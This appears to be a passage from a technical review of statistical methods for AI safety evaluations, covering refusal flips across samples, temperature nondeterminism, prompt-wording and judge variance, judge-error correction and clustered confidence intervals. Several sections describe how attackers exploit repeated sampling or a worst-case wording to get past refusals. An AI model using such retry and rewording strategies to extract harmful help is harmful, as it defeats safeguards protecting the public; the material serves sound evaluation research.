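The judge causes some of the flips. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests, but Claude, the judge, labeled the identical answers differently in nine cases. At least nine of the model's 81 flips at that temperature thus come from the judge. If Claude was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for around 50 of the 81. The same check for Llama found only one such case in 643. Merging labels also lowers the average flip rate across the four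 models, from 24.9% to 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance.

The flips were also concentrated in less dangerous requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89% of those for copyrighted text had less than 80% agreement among their 20 answers, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. Still, in half of the 454 combinations of model and request with at least one full compliance, an attacker would need no more than about two attempts on average. That figure leaves out requests on which compliance is too rare to appear in 20 samples.

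A higher temperature does not always make a model more harmful. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, possibly because the answers became less coherent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that safety failures became more frequent as the temperature rose, though some still occurred at low temperatures. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tested newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on requests that they refuse at temperature zero. As the temperature rose, more of these requests got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Larger models may be steadier, but Larsen leaves that question open.

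### Agents and newer models

The best evidence on repeated runs of agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two sets of tools and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a developer needs nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point one.

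Those numbers cover only prediction noise, since every run used the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total standard error for a single run with that score is 2.1 points, so data noise is also about 1.5 points (the two combine as variances).

The same agent solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five. The 15.5% figure is more relevant to a developer who wants a reliable assistant, but the 52.9% figure is usually more relevant for a dangerous capability, because a malicious user can try again.

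Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, found a case in which this distinction changes the conclusion. They tested Qwen3.8-27B on about 500 simulated business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. The training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support. But when each version had five attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once no longer differed significantly. The training seems mainly to have made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. If the tasks had been dangerous, a single-attempt test would have made the earlier version look much less capable than it was.

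Results for commercial models are more scattered. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. These scores come from a single task, and averages over many tasks vary far less. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) measured the capacity of ten models five times each. For the nine models without a temperature setting, the standard deviation was between 0.7% and 6% of the measured capacity, and models whose capacities differed by more than 10% never swapped ranks. The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero, and its results varied the most.

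### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so its output can vary between runs only if the calculated probabilities vary. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit format that is common for language models, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then rounds up to 1.0078. If the computer instead starts with 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each sum rounds back down to 1.

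The same request can get different results because of rounding combined with changes in the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that a graphics processor that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. However, *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the way the processor splits up its sums depends on the size of the batch. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

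The differences are tiny, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" was the most probable next word in one run, at 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In another run, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%. One changed token can then change the rest of the answer.

How often this happens depends on the model and the length of the answer. In Larsen's study, Llama gave identical answers to 73.4% of requests across all five seeds at temperature zero, while Qwen 2.5 did so for 17.6%. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 hard mathematics problems and MATH500 has 500.

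| Model | AIME, 16-bit (BF16) | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit (BF16) | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of thought, so a small difference has many chances to change a token. The effect is largest on AIME partly because each problem there is worth 3.3 points.

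Agents also write long texts, and Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at the recommended temperatures. For one agent, lowering the temperature to zero only delayed the typical first difference between two runs from token 5 to token 56. In one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and they used different search commands. Only the second run solved the task.

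Engineers can reduce this variation by using more precise arithmetic, which needs more memory and computation but makes near-ties much less likely to flip, as the 32-bit results show. They can also use routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that such routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B. The loss of speed was 62% at first and later about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a negligible loss with newly designed routines. *LLM-42* proposes a system that enforces identical outputs only for requests that need them.

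### The case against lowering the temperature

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, recommend temperature zero with a fixed seed for most evaluations. They tested six models on questions about compass directions, and most scores varied less with these settings and so needed fewer repeats. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because it can turn prediction noise, which repeated runs can remove, into data noise, which they can't.

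Suppose a model answers true/false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that chance is above 1/2 and always gets it wrong if below. This removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't reduce the total noise for one answer per question, which is 1/4 at both temperatures. At temperature 1, repeats could reduce that total toward 1/12.

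Wang found this pattern in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

The average score can change too. In Miller's other example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1, with an average of 2/3. The chance is above 1/2 for three quarters of the questions, so the score at temperature zero is 3/4. With 100 questions and one answer each, the standard error falls slightly, from 4.7 to 4.3 points, but the score is 8.3 points too high as an estimate of performance at temperature 1. Repeated answers at temperature 1 could reduce the standard error to 1.9 points without this bias.

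In a safety test, the bias can hide the whole problem. The first section gave the example of a model whose first token leads to a refusal 90% of the time. At temperature zero, every repetition of the test would produce a compliance rate of 0%.

Changing the temperature can shift a model's expected score a lot or hardly at all. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature zero, while another solved about 64% at both 0.2 and zero. In Blackwell and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on the larger question set rose from 55% to 59% with temperature zero and a fixed seed. A score at temperature zero is therefore the right quantity to estimate only if people will use the model at temperature zero. When the answer is a single token and the developer provides token probabilities, Miller recommends using the probability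 of the right answer as the score, which eliminates prediction noise without changing the temperature.

Testers can no longer choose the temperature for many current models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any temperature setting. Google recommends a temperature of 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may make them worse at complex tasks, according to *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026). Microsoft's documentation lists temperature as unsupported for the reasoning models the company hosts. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that requests sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to many providers, can succeed even when the model does not apply the requested temperature. A tester could then report results as coming from temperature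 zero when the model ran at the provider's default.

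## Evaluation scores across prompt wordings and judges

If every question follows the same instruction and the same judge labels every answer, asking more questions doesn't average out the effects of that instruction and judge. Going from 100 questions to 10,000 makes the standard error much smaller, but an interval computed only from the variation between questions narrows around the score for that one wording and that one judge.

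### Intervals that get worse as the test grows

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests, averaged over all reasonable wordings of the accompanying instruction. The rate varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The tester picks one wording at random and sends *n* requests once each. The true standard error, in percentage points, is √(3² + 30²/n), which includes both the variation between wordings and the noise from the requests. The usual formula, 30/√n, includes only the noise from the requests.

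| Questions | Standard error in the usual formula | True standard error | Coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 83% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 62% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 3.1 points | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 3.0 points | 15% |

Messing found the same pattern in a simulation in which wording, temperature and judge contributed equal variance. With one of each, the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value fell from 45% with 20 items to 5% with 2,000. Averaging over three wordings raised that share to about 52%. Averaging over three judges as well raised it to about 84%, and including three temperatures raised it to roughly 95%.

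The narrow interval is correct for a claim such as "this model complies with this instruction 10% of the time, according to this judge," but most safety claims are broader.

### Splitting the variance by source

Messing calls the full uncertainty of such a score total evaluation error and splits it with a method from psychological testing. A score for item *i*, with wording *v*, temperature *h* and judge *m*, is a sum:

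Y = μ + α_i + ρ_v + τ_h + λ_m + (αρ)_iv + (ατ)_ih + (ρτ)_vh + (αλ)_im + (ρλ)_vm + ε.

μ is the overall average, and the next four terms are the separate effects of the item, wording, temperature and judge. The terms in brackets are interactions, effects that appear only when these factors are combined. Suppose one judge marks an answer about medicines as harmful and an answer about picking locks as safe, while another judge does the reverse. Both report the same harmful rate, so neither is stricter overall, but the interaction (αλ) between items and judges is large. The last term, ε, is the variation that remains when all four factors stay the same.

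Messing treats items and wordings as random factors, because the tester could have drawn others and wants an average over all of them. Temperature and judge are fixed factors, meaning specific choices that aren't drawn from any obvious population. Adding items or wordings reduces the uncertainty from random factors. For a fixed factor, the tester should report how much the score depends on the choice. An average over three judges therefore applies only to those three, and the formula doesn't cover a fourth.

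Once a pilot has supplied the variances, a design study predicts the error of other designs. With *N* items, *V* wordings, *M* judges and *R* repetitions, and leaving out two terms for temperature,

variance of the score = σ²_α/N + σ²_ρ/V + σ²_αρ/(NV) + σ²_αλ/(NM) + σ²_ρλ/(VM) + σ²_ε/(NVMR).

Each variance shrinks only with the factors it involves. Suppose the variances, in squared percentage points, are 120 for items, 4 for wordings, 20 for items with wordings, 250 for items with judges, zero for wordings with judges and 160 for the rest. A tester who can afford 800 judgements could spend them in these ways:

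| Items | Wordings | Judges | Repetitions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2.8 points |
| 800 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 points |
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 points |

Wordings account for 85% of the total variance in the second design, even though their variance is only 4, because the other variance components are smaller with 800 items.

Messing estimates the variances with a mixed model, the kind of regression that NIST proposes for test questions, and recommends a pilot of at least 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions. Messing checked small pilots against full experiments for two scoring methods. The pilots identified the largest source of variance both times, but for one method the pilot's prediction of the total variance was about a quarter too low.

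### Judges that disagree about particular answers

Messing applied this approach to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, responded to 36 hazardous prompts. Messing dropped three refusals, leaving 141 responses. Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) each labelled every response as safe or unsafe eight times for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

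The judges rated 94% of the responses as safe. The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about which particular responses were safe. Differences between the responses contributed about 18%, and unexplained variation between repetitions about 28%. Wording and temperature each accounted for less than 5%.

The tested models wrote their responses only once, and the judges scored the same texts every time. The results therefore show only that a judge's temperature had little effect on its scores for fixed texts. This doesn't contradict Larsen's finding that refusals flip more often at higher temperatures, because Larsen sampled the tested models again. Likewise, the small effect of wording applies to the judge's instruction and isn't evidence about the effect of rewording a harmful request.

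The 44% is imprecise because most of it depends on the eight or nine responses, only about 6% of the total, on which judges disagreed. It also depends on the scale, and rose to 87% when Messing modelled the log-odds of a safe verdict instead of its probability. The ranking is more stable, since disagreement between judges remained one of the two largest sources of variation whichever judge Messing left out.

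Stronger judges did not agree more with each other. On 24 of the benchmark's items, disagreement about particular responses made up 24% of the variance for the original three judges and 61% for three stronger ones, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. With so few items, one or two borderline responses could account for much of the difference, but the result is still evidence against the idea that the disagreement comes from including a weak judge.

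Messing measured coverage by treating each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature as the only one a tester had used. The naive interval, computed from the spread between responses, contained the average over all combinations in 80% of cases. An interval that also included the other sources of variation contained it in 93%. For ratings of political ideology on a five-point scale, the naive interval contained the average in only 49% of cases.

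Even the 80% coverage is probably too high. All 45 combinations and the average they were compared with used the same 141 responses, so an unlucky draw of responses could not cause a miss, as it could in a real replication with new responses. The average also came from the judges themselves, so an interval could cover it and still be wrong about how many responses were harmful.

For this benchmark, the design study predicts that doubling the number of responses would cut the variance by 39%, while relying on a single judge would raise it by 106%. Using three wordings and three judges once each would halve the standard error of the simplest design, but would take nine times as many judgements. Using all 120 judgements per response would reduce it by only another 3%. A larger test partly averages out disagreement about particular responses, but not the effect of one judge being consistently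 stricter than the others.

Averaging over judges can also improve accuracy, but the gain was small in Messing's one comparison with human ratings. Nine people rated 50 responses about state institutions for favourable treatment of a country. A single combination of judge and temperature matched the human majority 76% of the time on average, while the average over judges and temperatures matched it 80% of the time. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

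### Rewording what the tested model reads

Changes to the tested model's own prompt can have larger effects. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) report that paraphrasing the prompt changed accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by up to 10%. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varied the few-shot examples, which are solved sample questions placed in the prompt. Over eight runs of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, each model's best and worst scores differed by up to 12 percentage points, partly because of sampling noise.

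Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, because a rigid scoring rule can mark a correct answer as wrong when its form is unexpected. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across templates was 28 points when software compared the probabilities of the answer options, and 0.5 points when a language model judged the written answers. The same change in scoring raised the average rank correlation between templates, for four open models, from 0.30 to 0.92.

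Average scores can stay steady while individual answers change. Human annotators checked 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, and on 27% of them at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. Two different judges in Hua and colleagues' study gave nearly the same scores, probably because they had a reference answer to compare with. Judges have no reference answer when they decide whether a half-hearted refusal is harmful.

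### Two ways to average over wordings

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose testing a model on a random sample of wordings that preserve the question's meaning, and reporting both the average and the spread. Their recipe sets the size of the sample as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error and the chance of exceeding it. They suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. Define the possible variations, such as different instructions, answer formats or few-shot examples.
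3. Run a cheap reference model on a large number of them, 100 in their study, and treat its average as the truth.
4. Draw many smaller samples from these results and find the smallest size at which the error is nearly always acceptable.
5. Test all models on a sample of that size.

If the average is normally distributed, the number of wordings needed is about (1.645 × *w*/error)², where *w* is the standard deviation between wordings. With a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the earlier example, 25 wordings are needed, but with 1 point only three are. Lior and colleagues found that the number depended on the model and the benchmark. For the five models they compared, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ranges of scores across wordings often overlapped so much that a tester could pick a wording to support a preferred ranking.

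Li and colleagues' remedy, instance-level randomization, is to draw new settings for every question. If *n* scores each have variance *s*² and an average correlation *r*, the variance of their mean is

(s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

A shared wording makes *r* positive because it shifts many scores in the same direction. In the earlier example *r* is only 0.01, but with 400 questions it multiplies the variance by five. If every question gets its own random wording, the shifts are independent and *r* falls to zero. The usual formula is then correct again, and the standard error drops from 3.4 to 1.5 points.

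In Li and colleagues' experiments, randomization reduced the average correlation between questions from 0.46 to 0.12 on one benchmark and from 0.18 to 0.09 on another. It also reduced the number of runs needed to reach a standard deviation of 2 points from 6.5 to about three. Li and colleagues also found that some models respond to the same settings in opposite ways, so a fixed setting can favour one model in a comparison.

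Randomization needs many wordings. If the tester has only five and spreads them over 400 questions, the variance between wordings still adds 3²/5 to the variance of the average score, and the standard error is 2.0 points. Randomization also doesn't show how well the model does with any particular wording. Testing all 400 questions under each of 25 wordings takes 10,000 answers instead of 400, but it can reveal that one wording defeats the model's safeguards.

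### What a set of paraphrases represents

Both remedies average over a population of wordings, but that population is not clearly defined. Unlike a pollster, who can draw names from a register of voters, an evaluator has no list of possible wordings to sample from. Lior and colleagues make the convenient assumption that all wordings with the same meaning are equally likely, but people use some wordings more often than others.

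A language model usually writes the paraphrases, so they reflect that model's habits. Messing had a Claude model rephrase a single instruction, and regards the resulting estimate of wording variance as a lower bound because people would probably write more varied instructions. Paraphrasing can also change the task. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human checkers accepted 90% of automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% for another. If a tester keeps the rejected paraphrases, some of the measured sensitivity to wording comes from the model correctly following a different instruction.

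A set of paraphrases is therefore more like a list of conditions the tester chose than a random sample. The average over that list is a valid quantity to estimate if the tester reports how they made the list. Requests from real users would be closer to a random sample, at least of those users' behaviour. A variance estimate from a handful of wordings is also imprecise. Messing found that with only three wordings, "95%" intervals could contain the true value as little as 80 to 90% of the time, and recommends wider intervals based on simulated data.

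*State of What Art?* recommends choosing how to summarize scores across prompts based on what the evaluator needs to know. On one benchmark, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones under their best instructions but did worse on average across instructions. Li and colleagues object that the best and worst prompts may not reflect ordinary use.

Their objection holds for harm that ordinary users run into by accident, such as wrong medical advice, where the average over realistic wordings is the right measure, but it fails for deliberate misuse. Suppose a model gives dangerous help 1% of the time under nine wordings and 60% of the time under a tenth. The average is 6.9%, but an attacker who finds the tenth wording can keep using it and share it. A claim that a model resists misuse should therefore be based on the worst wording an attacker could plausibly find.

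The compliance rate under the worst wording is harder to estimate than the average across wordings. If a model complies 10% of the time under each of 20 wordings and the tester samples 50 answers per wording, the highest observed rate will average more than 18% by chance alone. Sampling new answers to the wording that scored worst removes this error. The tester may still underestimate the worst rate, because the list may not include the worst wording. Wordings can also differ in failures too rare for a test of this size to detect.

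### Reporting the best of many configurations

A developer can benefit from the same statistical effect by trying several configurations and reporting the most favourable score. If the scores vary around the same true value with standard deviation σ, the best of *K* scores beats that value on average by σ times the expected maximum of *K* standard normal draws. This expected maximum is about 1.54 for ten configurations and 2.0 for 27. If the true harmful rate is 10% and σ is 3 percentage points, the lowest of ten results would average 5.4%.

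Messing estimates that choosing the best of ten configurations would improve a result on the safety benchmark by about 6 points. For the ideology ratings, using three judges cut the advantage of such a choice by 30%, while using eight wordings with one judge cut it by 12%. Using five wordings and three judges together cut it by 46%.

Messing cites research showing that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best score. The variants were different versions of the model, so the best one may have scored higher partly because it was better. Nalbandyan and colleagues say that typical evaluations often report a model's best-case performance under carefully selected settings.

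Choosing the highest-scoring prompt also misleads well-meaning developers. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked prompt frequently changed between evaluation conditions, especially in small tests. It suggests ranking prompts by the lower end of a confidence interval, which penalises those whose high scores are uncertain. To get an unbiased score for the chosen prompt, a developer also has to test it on new questions, because the score that ranked it first is too high on average.

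### Correcting for a judge's known errors

More judges and wordings reduce noise, but a tester who knows how often a judge errs can also correct its bias. This takes two numbers from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags as harmful, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true harmful rate is θ, the judge will on average flag a share

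p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

If 10% of answers are harmful, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% correctly flags 8% of all answers and wrongly flags 4.5%, for a total of 12.5%. If 1% are harmful, it flags 5.75%, nearly six times the true rate, and if 50% are harmful, it flags only 42.5%. Most of the flags can therefore be false alarms when the model is fairly safe.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the equation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

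θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.125 − 0.05)/0.75, or 10%. The correction adds uncertainty of its own, because the tester has to estimate the judge's error rates. With *n* test answers and a calibration set of *m*₀ harmless and *m*₁ harmful answers, the variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

For 1,000 test answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error is 3.0 points and the 95% interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. The uncorrected interval, 10.5% to 14.5%, is much narrower and misses the true rate. Lee and colleagues simulated a less accurate judge 10,000 times and found that the uncorrected interval had almost no coverage at most true rates, while the corrected one stayed close to 95%. (Their version adds small adjustments for limited data.)

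Three quarters of the variance in the example comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so Lee and colleagues' rule divides the labels unequally, between about 156 harmless and 44 harmful answers. This lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. But if people labelled 200 randomly chosen test answers without a judge, the standard error would be 2.1 points. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges was accurate enough to beat direct human labelling, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

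The formula also works poorly when harm is rare. If the judge in the example flags 4% of answers, the corrected rate is −1.3%, which Lee and colleagues' method sets to zero. The model may still produce harmful answers, but the corrected rate can't separate them from the judge's false alarms.

The calibration set can contain a different share of harmful answers from the test, because the correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. These are the same in both sets if the judge is as likely to flag a harmful answer in one as in the other, and likewise for a harmless answer. The share of flags that are correct still depends on how many answers are harmful. If half of the calibration answers are harmful, 94% of the judge's flags there will be correct, compared with 64% in a test where a tenth are harmful, so a method that applied the 94% to the test would be badly wrong.

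That condition can fail when the answers come from different models. Suppose a second model also gives harmful answers 10% of the time, but its style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 5% to 8%. The judge flags 15.2% of its answers. A correction that still assumes a 5% false-alarm rate gives an estimate of 13.6% harmful answers, so the second model wrongly appears more harmful than the first.

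Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, where an answer key supplies the truth. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of the difference:

| Method | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
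| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse because the formula divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, a measure of judge quality called Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. An error of 2 points in the flagged rate becomes 2.7 points after correction when *J* is 0.75, but 20 points when *J* is 0.1. For Mistral Large, *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

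PPI++ starts from the average human label for the evaluated model and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, giving them little weight when the judge is poor. It was the only method to get the direction of the difference right, but its interval still did not contain the true value.

Fiedler advises reporting sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with confidence intervals, and checking whether *J* differs between models before applying the same correction to them. A shared correction can still mislead when this check finds no difference. On mathematics questions, the models' values of *J* were compatible with being equal and their true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. When a judge's *J* is low, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim rather than choosing the method with the most favourable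 estimate.

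## Confidence intervals for a failure rate

Even with a fixed wording and a judge that makes no mistakes, a tester has to compute a confidence interval from a list of passes and failures. Its width depends mostly on which results the tester treats as independent.

Suppose a test has 200 harmful prompts in 20 families of ten, such as ten requests for help with credit card fraud. The tester samples five answers to each prompt, 1,000 in all, and finds 30 failures, an observed failure rate of 3%. All 30 come from six prompts in a single family, and the model fails on all five samples for each of those six.

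### Three standard errors for one test

If all 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.5 points. But the five answers to each prompt always agreed, so the last four added almost nothing about other prompts. Averaging them first, as Miller advises, leaves 200 prompt scores, of which six are 1 and the rest are 0. The ordinary standard error of their mean is

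SE = √( Σ_i (s_i − s̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

where s_i is the score of prompt *i*, s̄ the average score and *n* the number of prompts. This gives 1.2 points.

The six failing prompts also resemble each other, and whatever makes the model fail on one of them probably makes it fail on the others. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this. With s_ic as the score of prompt *i* in family *c*, it is essentially

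SE_clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) ]² ).

The formula adds up the deviations within each family before squaring them, so failures in the same family raise the result more than the same number of failures spread across families. The deviations in the failing family add up to 6 − 10 × 0.03 = 5.7, and those in each of the other 19 families add up to −0.3. The squares total 34.2. Taking the square root and dividing by 200 gives 2.9 points. If the six failing prompts had come from six different families, the result would have been 1.0 point.

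| Unit treated as independent | Number of units | Standard error | Normal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 0.5 points | 1.9% to 4.1% |
| Prompts | 200 | 1.2 points | 0.6% to 5.4% |
| Families | 20 | 2.9 points | −2.7% to 8.7% |

A tester who reports the top row claims more than five times the precision of the bottom row from the same data.

Differences on real benchmarks are of similar size. Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage on average.

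The square of this ratio is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives an approximation for it:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1),

where *B* is the number of prompts per family and ρ the share of the total variance that lies between families. In the example, ρ is about 0.56 and the design effect is 6. The 200 prompts, with their 1,000 answers, therefore carry about as much information as 33 independent prompts.

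Adding new families of prompts narrows the interval more than adding prompts to existing families. Anglin gives an example with texts grouped by person instead of prompts grouped by family. For 400 texts, a ρ of 0.1 and a true rate of 90%, the 95% interval extends 4.3 percentage points on either side of the estimate if each person contributes 10 texts, and 9.3 points if each contributes 50.

Clustering by family is right if the tester could have drawn other families and wants to make a claim about those too. If the 20 families are the complete list of harms that a policy covers, sampling noise comes only from the choice of prompts within each family, and the standard error falls to 0.8 points.

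### Two versions on the same prompts

Suppose the developer retrains the model, and the new version fails on only two of the six prompts. Its failure rate is 1%, an improvement of 2 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. But both versions answered the same prompts, so the tester can work with the difference on each prompt instead. Miller's paired standard error puts those differences into the ordinary formula, which is equivalent to

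SE_paired = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 r SE_A SE_B ),

where *r* is the correlation between the two versions' scores. Here *r* is 0.57 and the result is 1.0 point. The interval for the improvement runs from 0.1 to 3.9 points, which just excludes zero.

However, all the improvement came from one family. Applying the clustered formula to the differences gives a standard error of 1.9 points and an interval from −1.8 to 5.8. The test shows that the new version does better on that family, but is weak evidence that the new version does better on families outside the test.

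*QFrBLiMa* (2026), a benchmark of Quebec French, compares models with a test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If two models were equally good, the difference on each cluster of related sentences would be equally likely to favor either one. The test flips the signs of the cluster differences at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. In the retraining example, only one family differs, so every flip gives a difference of the same size and the p-value is 1. At least six families must differ for a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

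Before running a comparison, a tester can work out how many prompts it needs. Miller's formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference the tester wants to detect, and ω² is the variance across prompts of the difference between the two models' true rates. The σ² terms are the models' prediction noise, divided by the number of answers per prompt. The two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a false alarm rate of 5% and a missed difference rate of 20%. In Miller's example, with no prediction noise and ω² equal to 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points takes 969 independent questions. A design effect of 6 would raise that to about 5,800.

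### Intervals for small samples

The clustered interval in the first table begins at −2.7%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The interval assumes that estimates scatter symmetrically in a bell curve, which is a poor assumption when 19 of the 20 families had no failures. With the usual small-sample correction, the standard error is 3.0 points, exactly equal to the failure rate. The two are equal whenever a single family contains all the failures, no matter how many there are, so in such cases the normal interval always extends below zero.

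The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For each possible true rate *p*, it asks whether the observed rate p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. The rates that pass form the interval

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with *z* = 1.96. It never goes below zero, and it doesn't shrink to a point when the tester sees no failures.

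Bowyer and colleagues tested how often such intervals contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The normal 95% interval contained the true rate in 92.5% of the 100-question tests. Under the same assumptions, its calculated coverage is about 77% for ten questions and 50% for three. Bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%. The Wilson interval stayed close to 95% at every test size, as did a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before seeing the results. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage, tended to be wider than necessary.

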